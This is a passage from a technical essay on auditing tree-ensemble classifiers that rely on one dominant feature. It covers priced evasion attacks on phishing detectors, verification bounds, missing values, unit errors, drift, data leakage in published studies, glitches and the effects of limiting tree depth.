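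The attack does more damage than the permutation score suggests. Shuffling A lowers the majority rule's accuracy by 14.25 percentage points, but setting A to harmless lowers the detection rate by 33 points. Shuffling leaves the incriminating value on half of the malicious sites, whereas an attacker removes it from all of them.

A sweep only covers the rows in the test set. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg et al., 2026) covers the whole input space. It divides the space into regions where the model's output is constant, then counts the regions from which changing only the chosen features can move the output by more than a set margin. The paper's program, XCount, estimates this count within a stated error at a stated confidence level. The paper tests XCount on 3,194 problems, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6.

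The count gives every region the same weight, however few real rows fall into it. The example has eight regions, one for each combination of A, B and C. Under the majority rule, reversing any one of these features changes the output in four regions. But reversing A changes the output for 37.5% of actual sites, and reversing B changes it for 31%. An auditor can use the count to look for dependence outside the test data, but it is a poor estimate of how many attacks would succeed.

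### The cheapest change over all features

The minimal evasion cost of a row is the lowest total price of any set of changes that makes the model misclassify it:

MEC(x) = min { C(x → x′) : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

Here f is the model, x is the original row, x′ is the changed row and C is the sum of the prices. If no permitted change works, C is infinite. The auditor should report the share of such rows separately, since a median over the remaining rows would leave them out.

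The table gives the minimal evasion costs for detected malicious sites in the example, under three possible price lists.

| Price of changing A, B, C | One-feature rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 for all sites | 1 for 45%, 2 for 55% |
| 1, 4, 4 | 1 for all sites | 1 for 37%, 4 for 8%, 5 for 55% |
| 4, 1, 1 | 4 for all sites | 1 for 45%, 2 for 55% |

The one-feature rule is much easier to evade than the majority rule when A is easy to change, but harder when A is hard to change. In the second case, attackers can always evade the majority rule at a cost of at most 2 without changing A, while evading the one-feature rule always costs 4. A model dominated by a hard-to-change feature can therefore be harder to evade than one that also uses features that are easier to change. The result also depends on whether one action can change several features. If copying a legitimate page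 sets both B and C to harmless at a cost of 1, every detected site can evade the majority rule at that cost, but copying the page doesn't affect the one-feature rule.

Besides the cost, the auditor should record which features change in the cheapest evasions. Under the majority rule, A accounts for 59% of all edits when its price is 1 and the other two features are priced at 4. It accounts for none when its price is 4 and the others are priced at 1. A's permutation share is 48% in both cases because its calculation does not use the attacker's prices.

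When all features are treated as equally hard to change, A could account for anywhere from 0% to 59% of the edits, because many sites have several equally easy evasions and the search returns only one. The auditor can repeat the search with ties broken at random to see how much A's share varies.

### Exact search

If each feature has only a few possible values, the auditor can try combinations of changes in order of total price and stop at the first one that the model misclassifies. This method, called uniform-cost search, needs only the model's outputs and always finds the cheapest evasion within the budget, if one exists. Allagan and colleagues applied it to a phishing detector with 30 three-valued features, where it took a median of 0.3 seconds per site. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features, the number of values per feature and the budget.

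For larger problems, Kantchelian and colleagues convert the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers accept problems in this form. The conversion has four parts:

1. Each distinct test in the trees, such as "domain age below 30 days", gets a variable p, which is 1 if the changed row passes the test and 0 otherwise. Constraints keep these variables consistent, since a domain younger than 30 days is also younger than 90.
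2. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the changed row ends there. Exactly one leaf per tree can have the value 1, and only if the row passes or fails the tests above it as required.
3. One constraint requires the sum of the active leaves' values to fall on the other side of the decision threshold.
4. The solver minimises the total price of the changes, written as a weighted sum of the p variables.

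The majority rule makes a small example if we write it as three single-split trees. Each tree adds +1 if its feature indicates a malicious site and −1 if it does not. Let p_A be 1 if A has its harmless value, and likewise for B and C. The sum of the trees is then 3 − 2(p_A + p_B + p_C). For a site where all three features indicate malicious, the solver has to

minimise c_A p_A + c_B p_B + c_C p_C, subject to p_A + p_B + p_C ≥ 1.5

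where c_A, c_B and c_C are the prices. Since each p is 0 or 1, at least two must be 1. With prices of 1, 4 and 4, the solver changes A and one other feature, for a total of 5.

An auditor can add constraints that enforce the data's rules, such as requiring exactly one non-zero value among several columns that encode one category. The method also works with other measures of change, such as the number of changed features or the largest shift in any feature.

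Exact search may not finish in reasonable time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their solver still found optimal evasions for a boosted model of 1,000 trees and a forest of 80 trees, both trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. On a boosted model trained to resist evasion, the search was still running after a day. An auditor who stops the solver early can still use its best solution so far, which is a working attack but may not be the one that changes the input least.

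Both standard tree models misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images, but they ranked lowest for robustness among the model families compared, under every measure of change that Kantchelian and colleagues used. Two linear models in the same experiment had the same error rate, but the one whose training method concentrates weight on fewer pixels was considerably easier to evade. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to its large weights on particular pixels. The result hints that concentration makes a model easier to evade, but the paper did not include the equivalent comparison for trees.

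### Guarantees and faster attacks

When exact search is too slow, the auditor can compute upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest change to an input that evades the model. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, because the smallest change can be no larger than the one already found. A verification algorithm gives a lower bound by proving that no evasion exists within a certain distance.

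Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, do this by representing each leaf as a box, the range of values of each feature that leads there. For a single tree, the algorithm measures the distance from the row to every box with the wrong class and takes the smallest. In an ensemble, a row lands in one leaf per tree, so a combination of leaves is possible only if their boxes overlap. The algorithm discards impossible combinations and bounds the worst total among the rest. It can stop at any time and still give a valid bound, which more computation can tighten. For a boosted digit classifier with 200 trees, which the group had trained for robustness, the method took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for mixed-integer programming. It proved that 78% of the test images would keep their correct label if no pixel's brightness changed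 by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an approximate attack that starts with a row the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original, changing the leaf in one tree at each step. On a standard boosted digit classifier, the changes it found were 2.07 times as large as the smallest change that would cause a misclassification. The attack took 0.237 seconds per image, while the exact solver took 375 seconds. Three other attacks found changes 4 to 14 times as large as the smallest, so an auditor who relied on one of them would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

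Changing one feature at a time is especially unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues restricted their search to single-feature changes, the average change it found on the digit data was about twice as large, because reaching a new leaf often requires changing several features together. A quick search can also choose a dominant feature when another would be easier to change. Kantchelian and colleagues' fast attack repeatedly changes whichever feature moves the model's output most, because it aims to change few features, however hard they are to change. Suppose A and B indicate a malicious site and C does not. In the example tree, changing A lowers the probability of "malicious" from 0.88 to 0.12, and changing B lowers it to 0.45. Either change is enough, but the attack picks A even if A is four times as hard to change.

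Auditors also need to check how a guarantee measures distance. Chen and colleagues limit the largest shift in any one feature, which suits pixels better than yes-or-no facts about a website. If the example's features are −1 or +1 and every threshold is 0, no shift smaller than 1 can change either rule's output. Both rules would therefore pass a verification test for shifts of up to 0.9, although an attacker can defeat the one-feature rule every time by buying an old domain.

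### Attacks that reuse the same features

An audit may need evasions for thousands of rows, and many of those evasions are similar. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 evasions each for a digit dataset and a web-spam dataset. In both, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions.

They used this regularity to shorten the search. They first attacked a few hundred rows and counted how often each feature changed. They then kept the smallest set of most frequently changed features (the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%) that passed a statistical test for missed evasions. For the remaining rows, they froze all other features and removed the branches that no row could then reach. Any evasion found on the smaller model also works on the full one.

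Cascioli and colleagues tested the restricted search on ten datasets, using boosted trees and random forests and both an exact and an approximate attack. The selected sets contained 19.1% of the features on average. The restricted search was 7.7 times as fast as the full search on average, but it wrongly found no evasion for 6.4% of the rows on average and 11.8% in the worst case. If it finds no evasion for a row, an auditor should run the full search before concluding that the row is safe. Cascioli and colleagues offer this as a second version of their method, which is slower than the restricted search alone but misses nothing that the full search would find.

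A fifth of the features is still far more than one feature. It is about six of the 33 features in the smallest datasets and about 150 of the 784 in the image datasets. The 19.1% also reflects the fixed steps of the selection, so some sets may be larger than necessary. The attacks could shift any feature by a small amount without penalty, so the counts reflect the model's weak points and not the limits on a real attacker. They are still a useful supplement to importance scores, and a feature with modest importance that changes in many evasions should be tested in a separate sweep.

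### Phishing detectors under priced attacks

Allagan and colleagues ran the most complete version of this test. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites, with 30 features, each coded as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They trained logistic regression (a linear model), a random forest, standard gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost. On unaltered test data, the four models had accuracies between 92.7% and 96.5%.

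The attacker in their study could only move features toward the legitimate value. They gave the features these prices:

| Feature group | Suspicious to neutral | Suspicious to legitimate | Neutral to legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, such as the certificate and the page's links | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Semi-domain, such as the length of the domain's registration | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Infrastructure, such as domain age and traffic | 4 | 8 | 4 |

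Under a second, strict price list, no change could make an infrastructure feature fully legitimate. Allagan and colleagues searched for the cheapest way for each of 300 phishing sites, all detected by all four models, to evade detection at a total price of up to 18. The ranges in the next table cover the four models.

| Features and prices | Accuracy before the attack | Median cost | Edits on the three most edited features | Evasions that begin with the most common first feature | Sites with no evasion |
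|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, base prices | 93–97% | 2 | 82–96% | 37–85% | 0% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure, base prices | 87–90% | 2 | 97–100% | 97–99% | 0% |
| The same eight, strict prices | 87–90% | 2 | 98–100% | nearly 100% | 17–19% for tree ensembles, 0% for logistic regression |
| Seven surface features, base prices | 86–87% | 1 | 88–100% | 83–90% | 0% |

With all 30 features, the median cost was 2 for every model, equivalent to moving one surface feature all the way from suspicious to legitimate. A budget of 4 was enough for nearly every site. For the boosted trees, the three most edited features were the certificate, where the page's links lead and where its forms send their data. An attacker who can only query the model would have done almost as well. When Allagan and colleagues replaced the exact search with a simple one limited to between 50 and 500 queries, the share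 of sites still detected at a budget of 2 rose by at most 8 percentage points.

The eight-feature set was meant to be harder to attack. It consisted mostly of infrastructure features but still included the certificate, and 97% to 99% of the cheapest evasions began with the certificate. Using this set lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points and left the median cost of evasion unchanged.

The strict assumptions about how hard each feature is to change made a difference only for sites with no easy change left. If a site's certificate already looked legitimate, the attacker could not improve it, and the infrastructure changes that might have worked instead were ruled out. As a result, the attacker had no way to get 17% to 19% of sites past the tree ensembles. The other sites were as easy to disguise as before, so an auditor who looked only at the median difficulty would have missed the improvement.

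Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is old and lacks many signals that current detectors use, so the exact costs may not apply to a modern system. An auditor can still repeat the procedure with current features and prices.

### Whether the choice of model matters

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the economics of features, rather than model complexity, determine robustness in phishing detection. They support this with a proposition about c_min, the lowest cost of any single change. If a fraction α of the detected sites can evade a classifier with one change at that cost, then at least that fraction has a minimal evasion cost of c_min or less. A corollary extends this to any group of classifiers, provided that at least a fraction α of the sites can evade each of them in this way.

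The proposition is true, but it assumes most of its conclusion. It covers only classifiers that already have the cheap evasions, so it doesn't show that other classifiers have them too. The example is a counterexample to the broader claim. With prices of 1, 4 and 4, α is 100% and the median cost is 1 under the one-feature rule, while α is 37% and the median cost is 5 under the majority rule, even though both rules face the same sites, features and prices.

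The proposition doesn't explain the median of 2 either, because it limits the median only when α is at least one half, and only 31% of sites could evade at a price of 1 with the full feature set. The agreement between the four models is therefore an experimental result, and a coarse one, since the costs are small whole numbers. With all 30 features, the middle half of the costs ran from 1 to 2 for logistic regression and from 2 to 3 for the random forest and XGBoost. With eight features and strict prices, the choice of model determined whether about a sixth of the sites could evade detection at all.

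The experiment also covered only a narrow range of tree models. The forest had a depth limit of 10, and both boosted models had a limit of 6. Allagan and colleagues did not vary these limits or train any of the models to resist evasion, so their results do not show whether either change would make evasion harder.

One of the study's checks suggests that prices are only part of the explanation. It multiplied the surface prices by four for the boosted trees, which made them equal to the infrastructure prices and higher than the semi-domain prices. The same three surface features still received 82% of the edits, probably because the model relied on them most. Another possibility is that many of the other features already looked legitimate on these sites, which left the attacker nothing to change in them. Comparing the edit counts with importance scores for the same models would help to separate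 the two explanations, but the study does not do this.

### Weak attacks and unstable explanations

An auditor who uses an unsuitable attack may conclude that a fragile model is robust. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) show how large this error can be in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They attacked random forests and XGBoost models on four cybersecurity datasets, allowing each feature to shift by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Their robustness score is the average accuracy over a series of limits from zero to 0.3. The results on a dataset of phishing addresses were as follows.

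| Model | Accuracy without attack | Score under ZOO | Score under HopSkipJump | Score under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |

ZOO changes each feature slightly and uses the change in the model's loss to estimate which way to move. This works on smooth models, but a tree's output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold, so most small changes have no effect and the estimated direction is close to random. Square Attack tries larger random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. HopSkipJump searches for the boundary between classes using only the predicted class.

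Rajhans and Khawarey raised ZOO's number of steps from 20 to 200 on the phishing data, and XGBoost's score did not change. Over five random seeds, XGBoost's scores under ZOO and Square Attack differed by an average of 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset. Which model type did better under Square Attack was less consistent. The forest did better on the phishing data, but XGBoost did better on one of the network-traffic datasets, scoring 0.299 to the forest's 0.184.

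These attacks did not account for the price of changing each feature and did not have to produce valid rows. Like the verification test above, they also cannot detect dependence on a yes-or-no feature. The standard deviation of such a feature, coded as 0 and 1, is at most 0.5, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations is at most 0.15 and cannot cross a threshold of 0.5. A model that depended entirely on one such feature would lose no accuracy under these attacks and would appear fully robust. Even a strong attack of this kind therefore cannot replace the sweep.

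Rajhans and Khawarey also found that attacks can change a model's explanations without changing its predictions. The ZOO changes that hardly affected XGBoost's accuracy still moved its SHAP values. Their stability index compares the movement at each attack size with the movement at the largest size, so a value near 0 means that even small attacks cause most of the movement. XGBoost scored between 0.06 and 0.16 on the four datasets, and the forests between 0.14 and 0.29, but the index does not measure how large the movement is. Under Square Attack, the two model types were level on one dataset, and the forests scored lower on another. The evidence that explanations can move while predictions stay the same is therefore stronger than the evidence that XGBoost's explanations are less stable.

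A successful evasion can also make the explanation favour the attacker. In the earlier example, A and B indicate that the site is malicious and C indicates that it is harmless. Before the attack, A's SHAP value is +0.319, the largest contribution toward "malicious". If the operator changes A by buying an old domain, the value becomes −0.319. An analyst reading the new explanation will see the purchased domain listed as the main reason to consider the site harmless.

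## Testing what happens when the dominant feature fails without an attacker

A dominant feature can also fail without an attacker. A supplier's feed may stop, a programmer may change a unit, or the feature may gradually stop predicting the outcome. An attacker changes only malicious rows, and only in the direction that helps them avoid detection, but a fault usually affects every row, so it can cause false alarms as well as missed detections.

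The three-feature example gives a simple formula for the damage. If A's accuracy after a fault is a, instead of the usual 88%, the one-feature rule is right for the same share of sites. The majority rule is right whenever B and C are both right (56.25% of sites), and it follows A when exactly one of them is right (37.5%). Its accuracy is therefore

0.5625 + 0.375a

If A's accuracy falls from 88% to 60%, the one-feature rule's accuracy also falls to 60%, while the majority rule's falls from 89.25% to 78.75%. When a failure affects only A, the majority rule loses three-eighths as much accuracy as the one-feature rule.

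### Missing values

How a tree treats a blank depends on the library. XGBoost gives every split a default branch for rows where the feature is blank. During training, as Chen and Guestrin describe, the algorithm tries both branches and keeps the one that reduces the loss more. If the feature was never blank in training, both branches reduce the loss equally and the default is arbitrary. In that case, scikit-learn's trees use the branch that received more training rows, and LightGBM treats the blank as zero.

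In the example, a blank in A therefore acts like a fixed answer. If the feed fails for all sites and the default is the harmless branch, detection falls as much as when every attacker sets A to its harmless value. The one-feature rule detects no malicious sites, and the majority rule detects 56.25% of them. If the feed fails for all sites and the default is the malicious branch, the one-feature rule flags every site, and the majority rule's false alarms rise from 10.75% to 43.75% of harmless sites.

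A default direction for missing values can be worse when it is learned from data than when it is arbitrary. If registries withhold the domain age mostly for new malicious sites, the algorithm learns to treat a missing age as a sign that a site is malicious. This is sensible until an outage makes the age missing for every site. Each split also has its own default, so a missing age can be treated as under 30 days at one split and over 90 days at the next, which is impossible for a real age.

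A count of missing values reveals an outage at once, unless upstream software fills the gaps with a zero or an average. In that case the auditor should track how often the most common value appears. Accuracy is a poor way to detect the failure. If only 1% of sites are malicious and A sticks at "harmless", the one-feature rule's accuracy rises from 88% to 99%, because the rule no longer raises false alarms. The share of sites it flags is a much clearer sign, since it falls from 12.8% to zero.

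### Changed units and codes

The thresholds in a trained tree stay fixed when the data change. If a supplier starts sending domain ages in seconds instead of days, a domain registered yesterday has an age of 86,400 and passes every test for an old domain. Changes in a feature don't affect the output once its value is past the last threshold, so all domains look equally old. If the supplier switches from days to years, a domain registered in 2006 looks about three weeks old.

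A tree ensemble returns an ordinary-looking score when the feature's value is inflated, whereas a linear model would multiply that value by its weight and produce an absurd score that somebody would probably notice. A useful check is therefore to compare the feature's range and quantiles with those in the training data and count the rows above the highest split threshold.

This check fails when the values stay within their old range. Suppose a data team rebuilds the table that turns categories into numbers and swaps A's two codes. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless sites, each code still appears as often as before, but A is right only 12% of the time. The one-feature rule's accuracy falls to 12%, and the majority rule's to 60.75%, which is worse than if A had gone blank.

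### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data or in a feature's relation to the outcome. A change in that relation is hard to detect without new labels. For example, attackers in general might start to prefer older domains, reducing A's accuracy to 60% in both classes. If half the sites are malicious, A still indicates "malicious" for half of them, and both rules still flag half. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the drop in accuracy either. Where B and C disagree, the example tree still gives the class A indicates a probability of 0.88, although that class is now correct only 60% of the time.

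A and B used to agree for 69% of the sites and now agree for 55%, while B and C agree as often as before. An auditor who tracks how often each pair of features agrees can therefore suspect A before the first labels arrive.

A COVID-19 model gives some idea of how much performance can change between settings. Yan and colleagues used XGBoost to build a single tree from the blood samples of 485 patients in Wuhan. The tree uses LDH (an enzyme that damaged tissue releases), lymphocytes and a marker of inflammation to predict death. *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* reports that the tree's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, falls from 0.97 one day before the outcome to 0.68 at 17 days before. Many of the test samples came from the last days, so the overall score overstated how well the tree predicts death earlier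 on. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* reports that on 120 Indian patients the tree's accuracy for severe disease was 65%, down from 100% in the Wuhan data, while its accuracy for death was 88%, up from 81%.

LDH is the obvious candidate to explain the poor Indian result. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients* describes another tree built on Wuhan patients, in which LDH at the root separated 87% of the samples with more than 96% accuracy. But nobody traced the poor Indian result to LDH, and differences in population or health care could also explain it. The model is also a single tree, so the case only suggests what might happen in an ensemble.

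### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers, and call this a lower bound. Two of their eight types of leakage readily produce a dominant feature. One is using a feature that stands in for the outcome, and the other is preprocessing the training and test data together. Duplicate rows inflate the measured accuracy without favouring any particular feature.

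Suppose A is a blocklist flag that analysts often set after confirming that a site is malicious. The flag is right 88% of the time in old records, but only 60% of the time for sites that nobody has examined yet. These accuracy figures are the same as under drift, but a leaky model performs badly from its first day in use. Its score on held-out data stays at 88% because those rows contain the same leak.

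Kapoor and Narayanan reran published forecasts of civil war. All four papers in their review that claimed complex models outperformed logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage. One of the four had reported near-perfect accuracy because its inputs included proxies for civil war. After correction, random forests and AdaBoost, an early boosting method, did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

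The clearest medical case is a model that, according to its developers, went into service. In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) trained 500 boosted trees of depth 5 on health records from Maine to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure in the coming year. On 680,810 patients from a later year, the model reached an AUC of 0.870, while earlier models had scored between 0.71 and 0.81. (The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who received the diagnosis above a random patient who did not.)

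Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) found in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that five of the model's top six features were common blood-pressure drugs. The model may therefore have been identifying people who already had the condition and were taking tablets for it, but whose records lacked the diagnosis. A test on a later year could not reveal this, because the later records had the same gap. The model's accuracy would not necessarily fall in use, since the prescriptions would still be there, but its prediction is of little value to a doctor who can read the prescription.

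It is unknown how much of the 0.870 AUC came from the drugs. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the AUC without them but could not compute it, and some of the drugs also treat heart disease, so part of their signal may be legitimate. They measured the effect of removing a feature from a different model, which predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. One of its inputs was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts after admission. Removing it lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the precision from 0.49 to 0.17. They do not name the type of model, so it may not be a tree ensemble.

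Preprocessing caused the most extreme failure. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that microbial DNA could identify 32 types of cancer, in most cases with 95% to 100% accuracy. *Machine learning*, a review of such tools in cancer research, describes their model as stochastic gradient boosting, which fits each tree to a random part of the data. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) checked the raw counts. For one adrenal cancer, the feature with the highest weight was a virus called *Hepandensovirus*. The raw data contained only two reads from this virus, both in one of the 17,625 samples.

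The signal came from normalisation, which was meant to remove differences between batches of samples but turned the zeros into slightly different numbers for different cancers. In the adrenal cancer, 71 of the 79 samples received the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the whole dataset had a value that low. One split on this feature identifies 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly flags 0.4% of the samples.

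Gihawi and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on the normalised values for 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero. The classifiers still had a median detection rate of 94%, and 14 of the 32 were at least as good as the published ones. So the leak affected many features, and deleting *Hepandensovirus* would not have fixed the model.

The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, partly by citing support from an independent cohort. *Nature* nevertheless retracted the original paper in June 2024, as Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reports. The later review *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* also lists the normalisation among the study's critical flaws.

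Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, because someone has to know whether a feature comes before or after the outcome. They are right, but both groups of critics used importance rankings to find where to look. For each leading feature, an auditor should ask when its value enters the record and what the raw value was.

### A stress test

The auditor can simulate most of these faults before they happen:

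1. Take held-out rows from after the training period. Record the accuracy, detection rate, false-alarm rate and share of rows flagged. Change columns together if they come from the same supplier.
2. Blank the feature, using the code that the live system would send. Run the rows through the whole pipeline, including any step that fills gaps.
3. Freeze the feature at its most common value, then at each extreme. If old records exist, also try last month's values, which is what a stalled feed would deliver.
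4. Shift the feature by plausible mistakes, such as days to seconds or dollars to cents, and swap its category codes.
5. Add noise in increasing amounts, and repeat each amount about twenty times. For a yes-or-no feature, reverse a random share of the values instead.
6. For each fault, report the new figures and the share of decisions that changed.
7. To test for leakage, rebuild a sample of rows using only what was known at the moment of prediction, and compare the accuracy.

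In the example, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless sites, steps 2 to 5 give these results. Each cell lists the one-feature rule's result first and the majority rule's second.

| Fault in A | Accuracy | Decisions changed | Sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% / 89.25% | – | 50% / 50% |
| Blank or frozen, read as harmless | 50% / 75% | 50% / 18.75% | 0% / 31.25% |
| 36.8% of values reversed | 60% / 78.75% | 36.8% / 13.8% | 50% / 50% |
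| Codes swapped | 12% / 60.75% | 100% / 37.5% | 50% / 50% |

Reversing 36.8% of A's values lowers its accuracy to exactly 60%, so this test also simulates drift. The last column shows why a monitor that only counts flagged sites would miss the last two faults.

Permutation importance would not have produced this table. Shuffling A lowers the majority rule's accuracy to 75%, just as a blank does, but it doesn't show that swapped codes would lower accuracy by twice as much.

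The noise test has a precedent in banking. In *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization* (2023), Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues, three of whom worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, trained XGBoost models of increasing complexity on California house prices. With a low learning rate, the error on clean test data did not start to rise again as the models became more complex. But when the researchers added random noise to every input, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of that input's own, the more complex models did worse. The experiment disturbed all the inputs together, so it does not measure dependence on one of them, but an auditor can apply the same noise to a single column.

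Cui and colleagues also split the error into parts. If the noise is independent of the data and its effect on the model's output averages to zero, the extra squared error equals the average squared change in the output, which an auditor can measure without labels. The independence assumption did not quite hold in their experiment, but the gap was small. Freezing or rescaling a feature violates the assumption badly, so those tests need labels.

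Noise of this size, like the small-shift attacks, cannot test a yes-or-no feature because it almost never pushes the value across the threshold. Reversing some of the feature's values, as in step 5, does test it.

### Glitches

Even a small measurement error can matter if the output jumps back and forth as the feature rises. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. For example, an admissions model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. Formally, a glitch is a set of three inputs that differ in only one feature, where the output at the middle value is either higher or lower than at both outer values. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in output divided by the distance between the outer values.

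In an XGBoost model for breast cancer, Chandra and colleagues raised one feature, the average number of concave points on the cell boundaries, from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539. The predicted probability of cancer fell from 0.80 to 0.29, then rose to 0.71. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. However, another input in the same row is a standard error of −0.6, and standard errors cannot be negative. A tree treats −0.6 like any other value below its lowest threshold for that input, so the same jump might occur for a patient with valid measurements, but the example does not show that it would.

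A glitch is defined for one feature at a time, but a model can have glitches in many features. Chandra and colleagues searched 15 models and found glitches in one of eight features in the least affected model and in all 16 features of a bankruptcy model. Glitches were less common near real data. The group searched near 2,200 test points for one model and found 34 glitches, compared with 258 places where a small change in the input altered the class. They found no glitches near the test points in three of the ten models they checked this way.

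Chandra and colleagues did not compare glitches with importance scores, so their paper is not evidence that dominance causes glitches. Some connection is plausible because a glitch needs at least two thresholds on the same feature between the outer values, and a feature that the trees frequently split on tends to have more thresholds. A yes-or-no feature like A has only one threshold, so it cannot have a glitch. The researchers conjecture that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not tested this. A practical audit check is to plot the output against the dominant feature for a sample of rows, in steps about as large as the feature's measurement error.

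### When a dominant feature deserves its place

Some features should dominate. Human papillomavirus is a known cause of cervical cancer, so a model of cervical cancer risk would be worse if it gave the virus only a modest role. *Hepandensovirus* had a similarly large role in the adrenal cancer model. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge about causes and measurement, which importance scores don't provide.

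Extra features may also add very little. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* describes models that used 25 inputs from 13,519 men. Age was among the leading predictors, and six inputs gave almost all of the performance, an AUC of about 0.77. Age is easy to record correctly and changes predictably, so heavy reliance on it would be hard to fault for unreliability.

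Forcing a model to use weaker features can lower its accuracy. By the formula above, the one-feature rule beats the majority rule when A is right more than 90% of the time. If A were right for 95% of the sites, the majority rule would score 91.9%, about three points less than the one-feature rule. If A occasionally failed and became no better than a coin toss, the one-feature rule would drop to 50% and the majority rule to 75% during those failures. Averaged over time, the one-feature rule would still be more accurate unless A was broken for more than a ninth of the time, or about 40 days a year.

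An average is the wrong measure if one bad week could ruin the operator, and it applies only if a broken feature stays in use until somebody repairs it. A fault noticed within an hour does little harm, so the team can keep the three points of accuracy. In the original example, however, A is right only 88% of the time, so the majority rule is more accurate whether or not A works.

Relying on more features protects a model only to the extent that they fail at different times. If the weaker features, B and C, come from the same page scan and the scan starts returning other sites' results, the majority rule falls to 67% even with A at 95%, while the one-feature rule is unaffected.

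## What limiting tree depth or leaf size does

Growing smaller trees is the easiest thing to try when a model relies too much on one feature, because it only requires changing the depth limit or the minimum leaf size. It can reduce reliance on a feature that the trees have merely memorised, but if the feature really predicts the outcome, it may have no effect or even increase the reliance. In the three-feature example, a tight limit makes the tree depend entirely on A.

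### The case for smaller trees

Small leaves give poor estimates of the share of malicious sites. In a leaf with m training rows, that estimate has a standard error of up to 0.5/√m, which is 16 percentage points for 10 rows and 5 points for 100. In the example, a sample of 1,000 websites contains about 61 where A indicates "malicious" and both B and C indicate "harmless". About 55% of such sites are harmless, so the leaf should output "harmless", but with only 61 rows it will output "malicious" by chance about one time in five. A larger minimum leaf size prevents splits based on such uncertain differences.

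Deep trees can also model interactions among more features than most datasets have enough rows to estimate. A tree of depth h tests at most h features on the way to any leaf, so limiting depth limits how many features can interact within one tree. *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification* (Panton, Leech and Aitchison, 2023) cites a rule from statistics that if the interaction between two features is half as large as their separate effects, estimating it with the same precision takes 16 times as many rows. Ten-way interactions need far more rows than that, yet trees of depth 10 are common.

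A third argument for limiting depth is that a small change in the input has fewer chances to send a row to a different leaf. In an ensemble of 100 trees, a row passes through up to 600 tests at depth 6 but only 100 at depth 1. In an experiment by Cui and colleagues, noise hurt complex boosted models more than simple ones. They explain this by rewriting the model as a linear one with a yes-or-no variable for each leaf. Noise matters when it switches some of these variables on and others off, and a boosted model can have more leaves than training rows.

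The case for raising the minimum leaf size is strongest when a feature dominates because the trees memorised it. In the Amazon access data, each resource identifier has fewer than five rows on average, so a tree with tiny leaves can memorise the decisions for a single resource. A minimum of 100 rows per leaf forces the tree to pool many resources in each leaf, which should lower the identifier's importance on the training rows. Two of the boosting programs predicted better without the identifier, so relying on it less would probably not reduce their accuracy.

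### A limit removes the weaker features first

A depth limit removes splits from the bottom of the tree and always keeps the root. Because greedy training puts the strongest feature at the root, the limit mostly removes splits that could have corrected that first split.

In the example, a tree of depth 1 splits on A and predicts whatever A indicates. A tree of depth 2 also splits on B in both branches, but this changes only the probabilities. When A indicates "malicious" and B indicates "harmless", the site still has a 71% probability of being malicious, so the tree still predicts "malicious". A tree needs depth 3 to have a separate leaf for sites where B and C both contradict A, and in that leaf it predicts what B and C indicate.

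Minimum leaf size can block the same splits. With 1,000 rows, the third level would divide each half of the tree into leaves of about 251, 94, 94 and 61 rows. A minimum of 100 rules out every split on C, because each would create a leaf that is too small. The result is the one-feature rule again. A minimum of 50 normally allows all of these splits.

The table compares these settings. Its last two columns give the median minimal evasion cost for detected malicious sites, first when A is easy to change and the other features are hard, then the reverse.

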